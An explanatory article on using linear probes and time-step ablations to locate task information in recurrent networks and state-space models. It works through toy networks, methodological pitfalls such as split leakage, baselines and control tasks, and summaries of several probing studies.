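# Linear probes and time-step ablations as tools for locating task information in recurrent networks

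## Recurrent states and the questions asked of them

A recurrent network is a neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running record of it in a vector of numbers called its state. At each step it computes a new state from the old state and the current element, using the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) every time. It does not go back to earlier elements, so if the answer at the two-hundredth word depends on the third, the state has to keep the relevant information about the third word through all the words between.

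Training determines what a recurrent network's state holds, and the result is a long list of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have two simple tools for working out what those numbers represent. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a known quantity from the state while the network's own weights stay frozen. In a time-step ablation, the experimenter also keeps the weights fixed, but removes or replaces either the input at chosen steps or what the state carries through them, then checks what the network can no longer do. Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024) used both tools on the same networks in *Multiway Multislice PHATE* to check a method for drawing how hidden states change over training.

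For some years, recurrent networks seemed obsolete in language modelling because the Transformer had displaced them. A Transformer keeps a record of every earlier element and consults all of them, so the computation it needs grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network compresses the past into a state of fixed size, which takes less computation but loses information. This efficiency has brought recurrent networks back, and *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several large language models that now mix recurrent layers with Transformer layers.

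### The update and the readout

In symbols, the network computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ the state after that step, $f$ the update and $g$ the readout, which turns the state into an output. The state usually starts at zero. Written out for three steps, $h_3 = f(f(f(0, x_1), x_2), x_3)$, so the first input can affect the third state only by way of the first and second.

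The hidden state is the vector $h_t$ that the network outputs at step $t$, and people usually train probes on it. The full state is everything the network carries from one step to the next. The two are the same vector in some networks, but when the full state is larger, the three-step formula above holds only if $h$ stands for the full state.

There is also a small trap in the indices. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, compute $h_t$ from $x_t$, so their $h_7$ already reflects the seventh input. Xie and colleagues compute $h_{t+1}$ from $x_t$, so in their notation $h_7$ reflects only the first six. Anyone comparing claims about when a variable enters the state has to check for this. Here $h_t$ always means the state just after the network has read $x_t$. (A time step is one update of the state. Usually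 that means one input, but some networks also take internal steps, updating the state with no new input before they answer.)

### What each kind of network carries forward

The plain recurrent network has the update $h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$, where $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The hidden state $h_t$ is the network's full state. Chung and colleagues point out that this unit overwrites its content at every step. Information from step 1 survives to step 50 only if $U$ rebuilds it in each of the 49 updates between them, and the coordinates that hold it may change along the way.

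A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, can leave a number alone. Its update is

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\, h_{t-1} + z_t\, \tilde h_t,$$

applied to each coordinate separately. Here $\tilde h_t$ is a proposed new value, which the unit computes much as a plain network would, and $z_t$ is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input and the old state. With the gate at 0.01, a coordinate keeps 99% of its old value in one step and (leaving aside what each step adds) about 37% after a hundred. The GRU has no second store. It exposes its whole state at every step, so for a GRU, too, the hidden state is the full state.

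The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, does have a second store. It keeps a memory cell $c_t$ and derives the hidden state from it:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell is kept, the input gate $i_t$ how much new content is added, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. Both the cell $c_t$ and the hidden state $h_t$ pass to the next step, so the full state is the pair. The two can differ greatly. If one coordinate of the cell is 2 and its output gate is 0.01, the same coordinate of the hidden state is about 0.0096. If the gate then opens fully at the next step and the cell is unchanged, that coordinate rises to about 0.96. *Minimal Gated Unit for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) counts the cell as another hidden state, while *Understanding Hidden Memories of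 Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) uses "hidden state" only for $h_t$ and calls $c_t$ the "cell state".

State-space models are the newer family, and Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023) introduced, is the best-known member. The update is linear in the old state:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

The matrices carry a subscript because Mamba computes them from each input, using weights that stay the same across time steps. Gu and Dao call this selection, and it lets the model ignore some inputs and clear its state at others. They prove that in the simplest case, with one state number per channel, the update reduces to $h_t = (1 - g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$. This is nearly the GRU's update, except that the gate $g_t$ depends only on the current input, while a GRU's gate also depends on the previous state. A Mamba layer with $D$ channels and $N$ state numbers per channel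 carries $D \times N$ numbers forward but passes only $D$ numbers, $y_t$, to the rest of the layer.

Mamba's full state includes more than those $D \times N$ numbers. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, note that each Mamba layer moves information between positions through both the state-space update and a short convolution, which is a weighted sum over the last few inputs. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the convolution as a local memory. A program running the model one step at a time has to store those recent inputs, so they are part of the full state. Mamba-3 can omit the convolution, but its update uses the previous input as well as the current one, so it still needs information beyond $h_{t-1}$ from the previous step. Language models stack dozens of layers, and the full state consists of what all of them carry from one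 step to the next.

In work on Mamba, "we probed the state" can refer to different vectors. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, flatten the recurrent state into one long vector and probe that. Paulo and colleagues probe the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. The residual stream at one position feeds the layers above it and reaches the next position only through what those layers store, so it records what the model has computed at a step, not what it carries to the next step. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, also stress that the raw recurrent state and the output after projection are not equivalent. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, measured the error that results from saving the wrong vector. A Mamba block returns its own output and the incoming stream separately, so saving only the incoming stream gives a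 vector that is one block behind. That vector differs from the intended one by 31% in relative size in the middle of the model and by over 90% at the ends.

### Task variables

A task variable is a quantity that the experimenter knows for every sequence and that the task requires, or might require, the network to track. It can be fixed for the whole sequence, such as a cue shown at the start, or it can change at every step, in which case the experimenter asks about its value at step $t$.

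Jiang trained small networks on tasks that give clear examples of variables that change as the input is read. In one task, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the variable is the running parity, which is whether the number of ones so far is odd. In another, the input is a string of brackets, and the variable is the nesting depth, which rises by one at each opening bracket and falls by one at each closing bracket (the labels stop at ten). A network needs only the old value and the new symbol to update either variable, so both tasks are well suited to recurrent updates.

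The experimenter chooses which variable to probe for, and can easily choose one that is only similar to the one of interest. With two types of bracket, the openings "([" and "[(" have the same depth, but a network would need to store their order to close them correctly. Jiang's labels record depth but not order. Depth is also the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a state that stored only those two counts, and nothing about nesting, would encode depth too.

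### Four questions

People mean at least four things when they ask whether a recurrent state contains a variable, and they often answer one of these questions but report the result as an answer to another.

One question is whether the variable is present in the state at all, meaning that some function, however complicated, could predict it from the state better than one could guess it without the state. This is equivalent to asking whether the mutual information between the state and the variable is above zero.

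Linear readability is stricter than presence. A variable is linearly readable if a weighted sum of the state's coordinates plus a constant predicts it better than a stated baseline on held-out sequences. Every linearly readable variable is present in the state, but not every variable that is present is linearly readable. For example, suppose two coordinates hold $a$ and $b$, each +1 or −1, and the variable is their product. The state determines the product exactly, yet every linear classifier gets at least one of the four combinations wrong.

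Another question is whether the network uses the variable, meaning that its answer would change if the state held a different value of the variable and were otherwise the same. A network can carry a quantity only because it came in with the input, and the readout may never use it. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026), whose experiments attach a learned recurrent state to a frozen language model, uses a probe to test whether an earlier attribute is decodable from the state and interventions on the state to test whether the language model uses that attribute.

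The remaining question is at which step the variable arrived in the input and at which step the state stored it. These steps can differ because an input may barely change the state when it arrives. A variable like parity has no single step of arrival, since it depends on every input.

The study by Yarden and colleagues is useful for comparing the questions. They gave Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name, then a long phonebook, and asked for that person's number. Since the name came first, a model could in principle have stored the matching entry and ignored the rest, but the models often failed. Putting a single marker word in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks. The number was in the input with or without the marker, so the open question was what happened to it after the model read it.

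They trained linear probes on the recurrent state at entries after the right one, replacing the phone numbers with twenty professions so that the classifier had a closed list to choose from. The profession was more readable with the marker than without it, and became readable at earlier layers. This fits a failure of storage, but it only correlates readability with accuracy, and on a slightly different task. An intervention gave stronger evidence. They copied the gate values at the ten or so tokens of the right number from the marked version into the unmarked one. Accuracy rose nearly to the level of the marked version, and the opposite swap lowered it. Scaling those same gates down by a constant factor, so that the steps wrote less into the state, severely hurt performance. Since the prompts stayed the same, these effects came from changing how strongly a few steps wrote to the state.

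A linear probe tests whether a variable can be read linearly from the network's state at the time steps used to train the probe. A time-step ablation masks the inputs or overwrites the state at chosen steps to test whether the network's answer depends on what entered or passed through them. This gives evidence about whether and when the network uses information, but does not identify the variable involved.

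### A two-unit memory network

Trained networks are hard to reason about because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A network small enough to work through by hand helps, because every state is known exactly.

This one has two units, so its state is a pair of numbers, and it has no gates and no second store: the hidden state is the full state. The task is to remember a cue $c$, which is +1 or −1, each half of the time. The cue enters at step 1 and sets the state to $(c, 0)$. Every later step has an empty input and turns the state by 90 degrees, taking $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. After step 5 the network answers with the sign of the first coordinate. As a single update with the same weights at every step, this is

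$$h_t = R\, h_{t-1} + (x_t, 0), \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with $h_0 = (0, 0)$, $x_1 = c$ and all later inputs zero. The task variable is $c$, and the five states are these:

| Step | Input | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $c$ | $(c, 0)$ |
| 2 | 0 | $(0, c)$ |
| 3 | 0 | $(-c, 0)$ |
| 4 | 0 | $(0, -c)$ |
| 5 | 0 | $(c, 0)$ |

Four quarter turns make a full circle, so the state at step 5 is the same as the state at step 1. Its first coordinate has the sign of the cue, so the network's output is always correct.

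Some working models also have a rotating memory. In Mamba-2, each step can only shrink the old state by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding to it. Lahoti and colleagues built Mamba-3 so that each step can also rotate the state, two coordinates at a time, by an angle that depends on the input. If the angle is fixed at 90 degrees and the shrinking is removed, one such pair of coordinates updates as the two-unit network does. They added rotation for tracking tasks like parity, which it solves directly by turning the state 180 degrees at every one and leaving it unchanged at every zero. On synthetic arithmetic tasks of this kind, Mamba-3 came close to a perfect score, while Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 without the rotations did no better than random guessing.

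## Fitting a linear probe at each time step

In the two-unit memory network, the table of states shows that the second coordinate holds the cue at step 2. We can't read a trained network with 128 units this way, and the cue may be spread across all 128 coordinates, with no single one tracking it closely. Fitting a linear probe means searching all weighted sums of the coordinates for one that predicts a variable such as the cue.

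### The procedure

The experimenter starts with a trained network and freezes its weights, then runs it on many sequences and saves the state after each step. Each saved state gets a label, the value that the task variable has at that point in that sequence. If the variable has $K$ possible values, the probe turns a state $h$ into $K$ probabilities:

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}.$$

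The probe's short form is $\mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$, where $w_k$ is row $k$ of $W$. Each value gets a score, a weighted sum of the state's coordinates plus a constant, and the probe predicts the value with the highest score. Two scores are equal along a flat surface, so the probe divides the space of states into $K$ regions with flat sides.

To fit the probe, the experimenter chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise

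$$L(W, b) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of saved states, $y_i$ the label of state $h_i$, and $\lVert W \rVert^2$ the sum of the squared weights. The first term is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The second is a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The loss has no false minima to get stuck in, so two people who fit the same data with the same penalty should get the same predictions. The score is the accuracy on sequences that played no part in the fit.

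For a variable that is a number, such as a running total, the probe is a regression $\hat y = w \cdot h + b$, which minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. Its usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average label. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement on always predicting the average. On held-out data it can fall below 0.

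A probe's sign accuracy and its $R^2$ can differ. At step 2 of the two-unit network the state is $(0, c)$, and predicting the cue $c$ by regression with penalty $\lambda$ gives the weights $w = (0, 1/(1+\lambda))$. With no penalty, the probe predicts $c$ exactly. With $\lambda = 1$ it predicts $c/2$, which always has the right sign but gives an $R^2$ of 0.75.

### One probe per step, or one for all steps

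A per-step probe has its own weights $W_t$ and bias $b_t$, fitted only to states from step $t$, so a task with 50 steps needs 50 probes. A pooled probe has a single $W$ and $b$, fitted to states from many steps.

The per-step probe tests whether any set of weights can read the variable at step $t$, while the pooled probe tests more strictly whether one set can read it at every step. In the two-unit network no single set can, because the state at step 3 is the negative of the state at step 1. However, the pooled probe is trained on many more labelled states, and it suits sequences of different lengths, where step 30 may be the middle of one sequence and the end of another.

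A pooled probe can also score well by decoding the position in the sequence instead of the task variable. For example, the nesting depth in a string of balanced brackets is always 1 after the first symbol, and large depths become possible only later. A pooled probe that recovered only the position from the state would therefore still beat a constant guess. Scoring the pooled probe separately at each step, against a baseline for that step, removes this advantage. Per-step probes don't have this problem because each is fitted to states from a single position.

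### Splitting by sequence

For a recurrent network, it is a mistake to hold out data by shuffling all the saved states and setting a fifth of them aside, though this is the easiest method. The network computes each state from the one before, so neighbouring states are often nearly the same, and a held-out state can be almost identical to one in the training set. For example, a GRU coordinate with its update gate at 0.01 moves by at most 0.02 in a step.

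Suppose an experimenter has 50 sequences of 200 steps each and labels each whole sequence by coin toss, so the labels are unrelated to the network. If the states of each sequence lie close together and away from those of other sequences, the 10,000 states form 50 tight clusters. A linear classifier on a 128-number state can separate 50 clusters however they are labelled. After a shuffled split, nearly every held-out state has close neighbours from its own sequence in the fitting set, so the probe scores close to 100%. If the experimenter holds out ten whole sequences instead, the probe scores about 50%.

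The dependence between states from the same sequence also affects the error bars. Suppose a probe is right on 90% of the states from 100 held-out sequences of 200 steps. Treating the 20,000 states as independent gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If the probe tends to be right or wrong for a whole sequence at a time, the standard error is closer to 3 points.

Even when the data are split by sequence, copies of the fitting states can end up in the test set if the strings are short and use few symbols. Two strings that begin with the same five symbols put a network in exactly the same states for those five steps. The experimenter then has to drop the duplicates or split by opening symbols. The penalty $\lambda$ also has to be chosen on separate data, because choosing it by test score makes that score too high.

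### State size, sample size and penalty

A linear classifier with $d$ coordinates and a constant can fit any two-way labelling of $d + 1$ points, barring special arrangements such as three points on a line. In regression, overfitting increases gradually with $d$. If the target is pure noise, an unpenalised fit has an average $R^2$ of $d/(N-1)$ on the $N$ fitting examples. With 128 coordinates and 256 independent examples, this average is about 0.5, and the probe would score around −1 on new data (assuming normally distributed states and noise). With 10,000 examples, the fitting $R^2$ for noise drops to about 0.01.

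Differences in state size complicate comparisons between networks. A larger state gives the probe more weights, which helps if the extra coordinates carry information about the variable but otherwise adds noise to the fit. For example, a Mamba layer with 4,000 channels and 16 numbers per channel has a state of 64,000 numbers, so a probe for a ten-valued variable would need about 640,000 weights. Few experiments have that many sequences, so the regularization penalty largely determines what the probe can learn.

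The penalty shrinks the probe's weights most along directions in which the state varies little. This can be calculated for the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the states vary along them. In a penalised regression, the weight along a component with variance $s^2$ is the unpenalised weight times $s^2/(s^2 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a component with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 9%. The probe can therefore miss a variable stored in small variations of the state, even if the same penalty has little effect on a variable stored in large ones. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance before the fit helps when the cause is a single low-variance coordinate, such as one behind a nearly closed output gate in an LSTM, but not when the variable lies in a low-variance combination of high-variance coordinates.

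### Two accounts of how a network does arithmetic

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, used probes at every step, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to decide between two explanations of a network's behaviour. They acknowledged similar analyses from the year or so before. They trained 20 GRUs, each with 15 units, on fully bracketed sums of up to seven whole numbers between −10 and 10, such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). Each GRU read the sum one symbol at a time, and a linear output layer then gave the answer. Most also did well on lengths missing from the training set, with errors that grew slowly with length. Hupkes and colleagues analysed the best one.

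One way to solve such an expression is recursive: work out each bracket by itself, and keep the unfinished results of the outer brackets on a stack until they are needed. The other is cumulative. It adds or subtracts each number from a running total as soon as the number arrives, and keeps track of a "mode", which records whether the next number should be added or subtracted given all the minus signs in force. This also needs a stack, but only for modes. For the expression above, the two strategies call for these values after each symbol:

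| Symbol read | ( | 5 | − | ( | ( | 2 | − | 3 | ) | + | 7 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive: current result | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Cumulative: running total | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cumulative: mode | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | − | − | − | − | + |

Both strategies end with the correct answer, −1, so we cannot tell from the output which one the network uses. Their values differ at eight of the thirteen steps, and the comparison depends on those steps.

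Inspecting single units had given hints but no firm conclusion. Two of the 15 units changed sharply whenever the mode changed, but one of them had almost no weight in the output layer. Hupkes and colleagues then trained pooled linear probes to predict the recursive result, the running total and the mode. They kept the probes linear so that the probes would read out what the network had computed instead of doing the arithmetic themselves.

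On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the running total and 0.52 with the recursive result. The probe for the mode was right 98% to 100% of the time on expressions of up to five numbers and 93% on those with nine. The 0.52 correlation is weaker evidence for a recursive process than it may look, because the two strategies produce the same value at many steps, so the recursive probe would have some success even on a network that only kept a running total.

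The cumulative account fitted poorly on expressions that branch to the right, such as (5 − (2 − (3 − 7))). These should be easy under the cumulative strategy, because all the brackets close at the end and no number arrives after a stored mode has to be restored. The GRU's own answers were also much worse on such expressions, which suggests that the poor fit reflected a real weakness of the network and not just a limitation of the probe. The predicted totals also changed a little at every symbol, while the true running total changes only when a number arrives. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly approximated the cumulative strategy, but they analysed only one GRU, so we don't know how many others would do the same.

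### Networks trained to imitate a known automaton

The arithmetic study relied on guesses about strategies, but for some tasks, what has to be tracked can be derived mathematically. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. It accepts or rejects a string according to the state it ends in. The minimal automaton for a task is the one with the fewest states. For running parity, it has two.

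For any two states of a minimal automaton, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. Suppose two strings take the automaton to different states but leave a recurrent network in the same full state. The network would then give the same answer for both strings after that continuation, and one answer would be wrong. A network that makes no errors must therefore encode the automaton's state in its full state, so a linear probe tests only whether the automaton's state can be read out linearly.

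Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, ran this test on 1,350 networks. They had trained 1,416 plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs to imitate 59 automata, most of them random ones with up to 12 states, and kept the networks that were at least 80% accurate. They ran each network and its automaton side by side on 2,000 strings and labelled each network state with the automaton's state at the same time step, which gave about 10,000 different vectors per network. For LSTMs they joined the hidden state and the memory cell, so the probes had access to the full state.

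A pooled softmax probe (logistic regression) separated the automaton states without error in 91% of the networks. Linear discriminant analysis, another linear classifier, did so in 74%. Both methods succeeded in 88% of the GRUs. In an earlier study, *Representing Formal Languages* (2019), a linear map from network states worked well for small groups of automaton states but not for individual states. That study used plain recurrent networks, which may partly explain the difference.

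The probe's perfect accuracy applies only to the sampled states, and it may reveal little about how the network arranges them. Muškardin and colleagues also built networks by hand that imitate an automaton exactly, and the hidden states of these networks form one tight cluster for each of the automaton's transitions. The trained networks had at least as many units as the automaton has transitions. If a trained network formed clusters in the same way, a linear classifier would have enough weights to separate them under almost any labelling. The probe's accuracy would still show that no cluster mixes two automaton states, but not that the network had arranged the clusters in a way that makes them easier to separate linearly.

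### Reading how many steps remain

*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) uses a regression probe on recurrent networks trained to copy a sequence. Each network read eight symbols from a set of sixteen, then an instruction to copy them two, three or four times, and had to end its output with a marker. The input was zero at every step after the instruction, so the information that determined when the network stopped had to be in its state. Dräger trained five plain tanh networks with 128 units each, and all five stopped at the intended step on every held-out sequence.

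The task variable is the number of output steps remaining, $\tau = 8n - p$, where $n$ is the number of copies still to finish and $p$ is the number of symbols already produced in the current copy. Dräger fitted the probe to the first two principal components rather than all 128 coordinates, so it had only two weights and a constant, and overfitting was hardly possible.

Using only the leading principal components created a problem. These are the directions in which the states vary most, and most of that variation came from which symbol the network was producing. For example, suppose each state has two coordinates, $(10s, r)$, where $s$ is +1 or −1 for one of two symbols and $r$ is a count between −1 and 1. If the symbol and the count are unrelated, the first component is the first coordinate, and a probe on it cannot recover the count. Subtracting the average state for each symbol from the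 states with that symbol makes the first coordinate zero everywhere, so the first component becomes the count.

Dräger did the same with the real states, averaging the states for each emitted symbol, subtracting its symbol's average from every state, finding the two leading components of the remainder, and fitting the regression. All of these estimates came from 256 sequences, and the scores came from 512 others. $R^2$ ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across the five networks. Dräger also projected each network's states onto 32 random pairs of directions, and none of these pairs scored as high as the two components.

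Subtracting each symbol's average state makes the probe harder to interpret. The prediction is $w \cdot (h - \mu_v) + b$, where $\mu_v$ is the average state for symbol $v$. This is a linear probe on $h$ with a different constant for each symbol, so it uses the identity of the symbol as well as a weighted sum of the state. The method also works best when symbols are unrelated to the count, as they are in random sequences. If one symbol appeared mostly near the end, subtracting its average would also remove part of the count.

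The lower end of the range also looks less impressive when the error is measured in steps. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 32, as they are over a four-copy output, an $R^2$ of 0.73 leaves a typical error of nearly five steps, while 0.98 leaves a little more than one. The networks stopped on exactly the right step, so their states must have held more precise information than the two components gave.

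A probe for the remaining count could also succeed by combining a clock with a record of the instruction. Dräger therefore compared states that had the same symbols and the same number of steps left but came from different instructions. The distance between them was about a sixth of the distance between states one copy apart. Dräger also fitted a transformation that maps a state at the boundary between two copies to the state expected with one copy fewer to go. Applying it once made the network end one copy early in 99.5% of new sequences, and in 94.4% the whole shortened output was correct. The transformation acts on all 128 coordinates, so this result does not show that the two components in the probe control the stopping. Because every sequence had eight symbols, a single countdown and a pair of counters for copies and positions would give the same results. Among further networks trained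 on one to six copies, only two of the four that learned the task organised their states in this way at every count.

### Readouts, clusters and classifiers trained with the network

In many of these tasks, the network has its own linear readout, which has the same mathematical form as a probe. The readout's weights are part of the network and produce its output, whereas a probe's weights are fitted afterwards and don't affect the network. Training directly rewarded the arithmetic GRU for ending in a state from which a linear layer could read the answer. A probe that recovers the running total at the last step therefore adds little, but probing earlier steps can tell the experimenter something new.

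In the halting task, the readout outputs the end marker only when its score exceeds that of every symbol. This does not happen until the last moment, so the earlier outputs do not show whether five steps remain or fifteen. The probe distinguishes these cases much earlier. Dräger also trained linear state-space models on the task, in which the effect of the count instruction rotates in 64 planes. The planes' contributions to the end marker's score largely cancel while the model is copying and reinforce one another near the stopping time. The count therefore appears late in the readout, although the state has carried it since the instruction.

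Clustering groups similar network states without using labels, so it is useful when nobody knows what the network tracks, but the groups need not match any variable of interest. Muškardin and colleagues tried it on the same network states they gave to their probes. K-means, which assigns each network state to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, matched the automaton states perfectly in 58% of the networks when they allowed eight clusters per automaton state. It generally needed at least four clusters per automaton state to do well, since networks often represented the same automaton state in several separate places. A linear probe can give these places one label if they all lie in a single region with flat boundaries. Another clustering method did even better than the probes, but in some cases it produced around 1,500 clusters for 2,500 network states, and clusters that small are almost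 bound to contain only one automaton state each.

Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, proposed something that looks like a set of per-step probes and works differently. An ordinary sequence classifier computes its answer from the last state, $V h_T$. Theirs adds up contributions from every step,

$$f(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(V^{(t)}\right)^{\top} \mathrm{ReLU}(h_t),$$

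where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and each step has its own weights $V^{(t)}$. They trained these weights from scratch together with the recurrent network, and then read the weights to see which steps mattered for each class.

On most of their time-series datasets this raised accuracy, sometimes by a lot. On Adiac, accuracy rose from 49.6% for the best ordinary LSTM to 74.7% for the new version. On film reviews, the new version did slightly worse than an ordinary GRU. The gain shows why the classifier cannot replace a probe. A network that answers from its last state has to carry everything it needs to the end, but direct connections from every step to the answer remove that requirement. Training the two networks can therefore produce different states, so the new version's weights are little evidence of what the ordinary network stores.

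Those weights also do not measure importance by themselves. A step's contribution is its weight times its state, so a large weight on a coordinate that stays near zero adds almost nothing. When neighbouring states are nearly the same, training can also shift weight from one to the other while hardly changing the answer. A large contribution from step 40 does not show that the fortieth input mattered, because the state at step 40 may hold information from the third input. Barberan and colleagues considered fitting the same classifier to the states of an already trained network, which would have made it a linear probe on all the steps at once. They left this for later work because they expected it to be less accurate.

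## What a high probe score shows

If a linear probe reads a variable from a recurrent network's state with 97% accuracy, five conditions must hold before an experimenter can conclude that the network learned to represent the variable. The score must be higher than anyone could get without the network's memory. The answer must come from the state rather than from the probe's own training. The network's training must have put the variable in the state. The examples must be independent enough for the score to count as evidence. The probe must be reading this variable rather than another one correlated with it. Any of these conditions can fail while the other four hold.

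### Baselines without memory

The usual baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. For a recurrent network this baseline is often too low, because $h_t$ depends directly on the current input $x_t$, which may already be enough to predict the label much of the time. A second probe, fitted to $x_t$ alone, measures how often it is.

Suppose a recurrent network reads a random string of zeros and ones, and a probe on its state predicts which symbol is in the majority among the last three. Always guessing the same symbol is right half the time. Guessing the current symbol is right 75% of the time, since it fails only when both earlier symbols differ from it. A probe score of 75% is therefore no evidence that the network remembers earlier symbols.

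Accuracy can also fail to reveal information that the state holds. If the state holds the last two symbols, the probe can determine the majority when they agree and has a 50% chance of being right when they differ. Its accuracy is therefore 75%, the same as when the state holds only the current symbol. The average log loss (minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label) distinguishes the two cases. It is 0.81 bits with only the current symbol and 0.5 bits with the last two, so both measures are worth reporting.

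In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) show how high this kind of baseline can be. They predicted each word's part of speech from LSTM hidden states, using classifiers with one hidden layer instead of linear probes. Guessing each word's most frequent tag, without context, was right 89.9% of the time, and their best trained network reached 97.0%, so the network's use of context accounts for about seven points of its score.

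### Labels that only the probe could have learned

A probe is itself trained on thousands of examples. If the network's state identifies the current word, the probe can memorise which tag goes with which word, and a high score is then only weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs that read the text in both directions. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, matching the real frequencies of the 45 parts of speech, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. The task has no linguistic content, so a probe can do well only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

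| Probe on ELMo's first recurrent layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 weighted sums of the state | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real tags but differ on the random tags, which show that the large nonlinear probe can memorise almost any labels given to words. Dropout, which zeroes random units during training, is the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably help. Linear probes memorise least, but they still reach 71% accuracy on the random tags, so a linear probe's high score can also come partly from memorisation.

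Selectivity is best read as a joint property of the probe and the state. To succeed on the control task, a probe must be able to memorise, and the word must be easy to identify from the state, so a high control score may reflect either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works through prompts. The probe scored 74% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributed the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels.

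Control tasks also need adapting for small recurrent tasks. Running parity has only two input symbols, so giving each symbol a random label leaves the probe almost nothing to memorise. A better control gives a random label to each possible run of recent symbols. There are 128 possible runs of the last seven bits, and if older bits barely affect the state, a linear probe on 128 coordinates can usually fit any labelling of them. Testing on held-out sequences won't reveal this memorisation, because the same seven-bit runs occur there too.

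### Counting the bits

A probe that memorises needs many examples or many weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this requirement in bits. A sender has the states and the labels, and a receiver has only the states. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

In the online version the two of them agree in advance on the type of probe and how to train it. The sender transmits a first small block of labels at the full price, $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible values. Both then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block, so that a label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits if the probe gave it probability $p$. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

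$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $t_1$ is the size of the first block, the sum runs over the later blocks, and $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose a probe guesses the first ten of 1,000 two-way labels, and those ten examples are enough for it to give every later label a probability of 0.99. The first ten labels take 10 bits to encode and the other 990 take about 14, for a total of 24 bits. A second probe that ends with the same accuracy but needs 500 examples to get there, guessing until then, takes 507 bits.

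Voita and Titov also used a second code, which explicitly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and it led to the same conclusions. On ELMo's first recurrent layer, their probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, with online codes of 96 and 515 kilobits respectively. On the word vectors that feed the recurrent layers, accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for them was still nearly twice as long. The higher accuracy is presumably because a fixed vector per word suits a task with one tag per word and can't resolve words whose real tag depends on context. Of ten probe designs tested on these vectors, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none had a shorter code for them.

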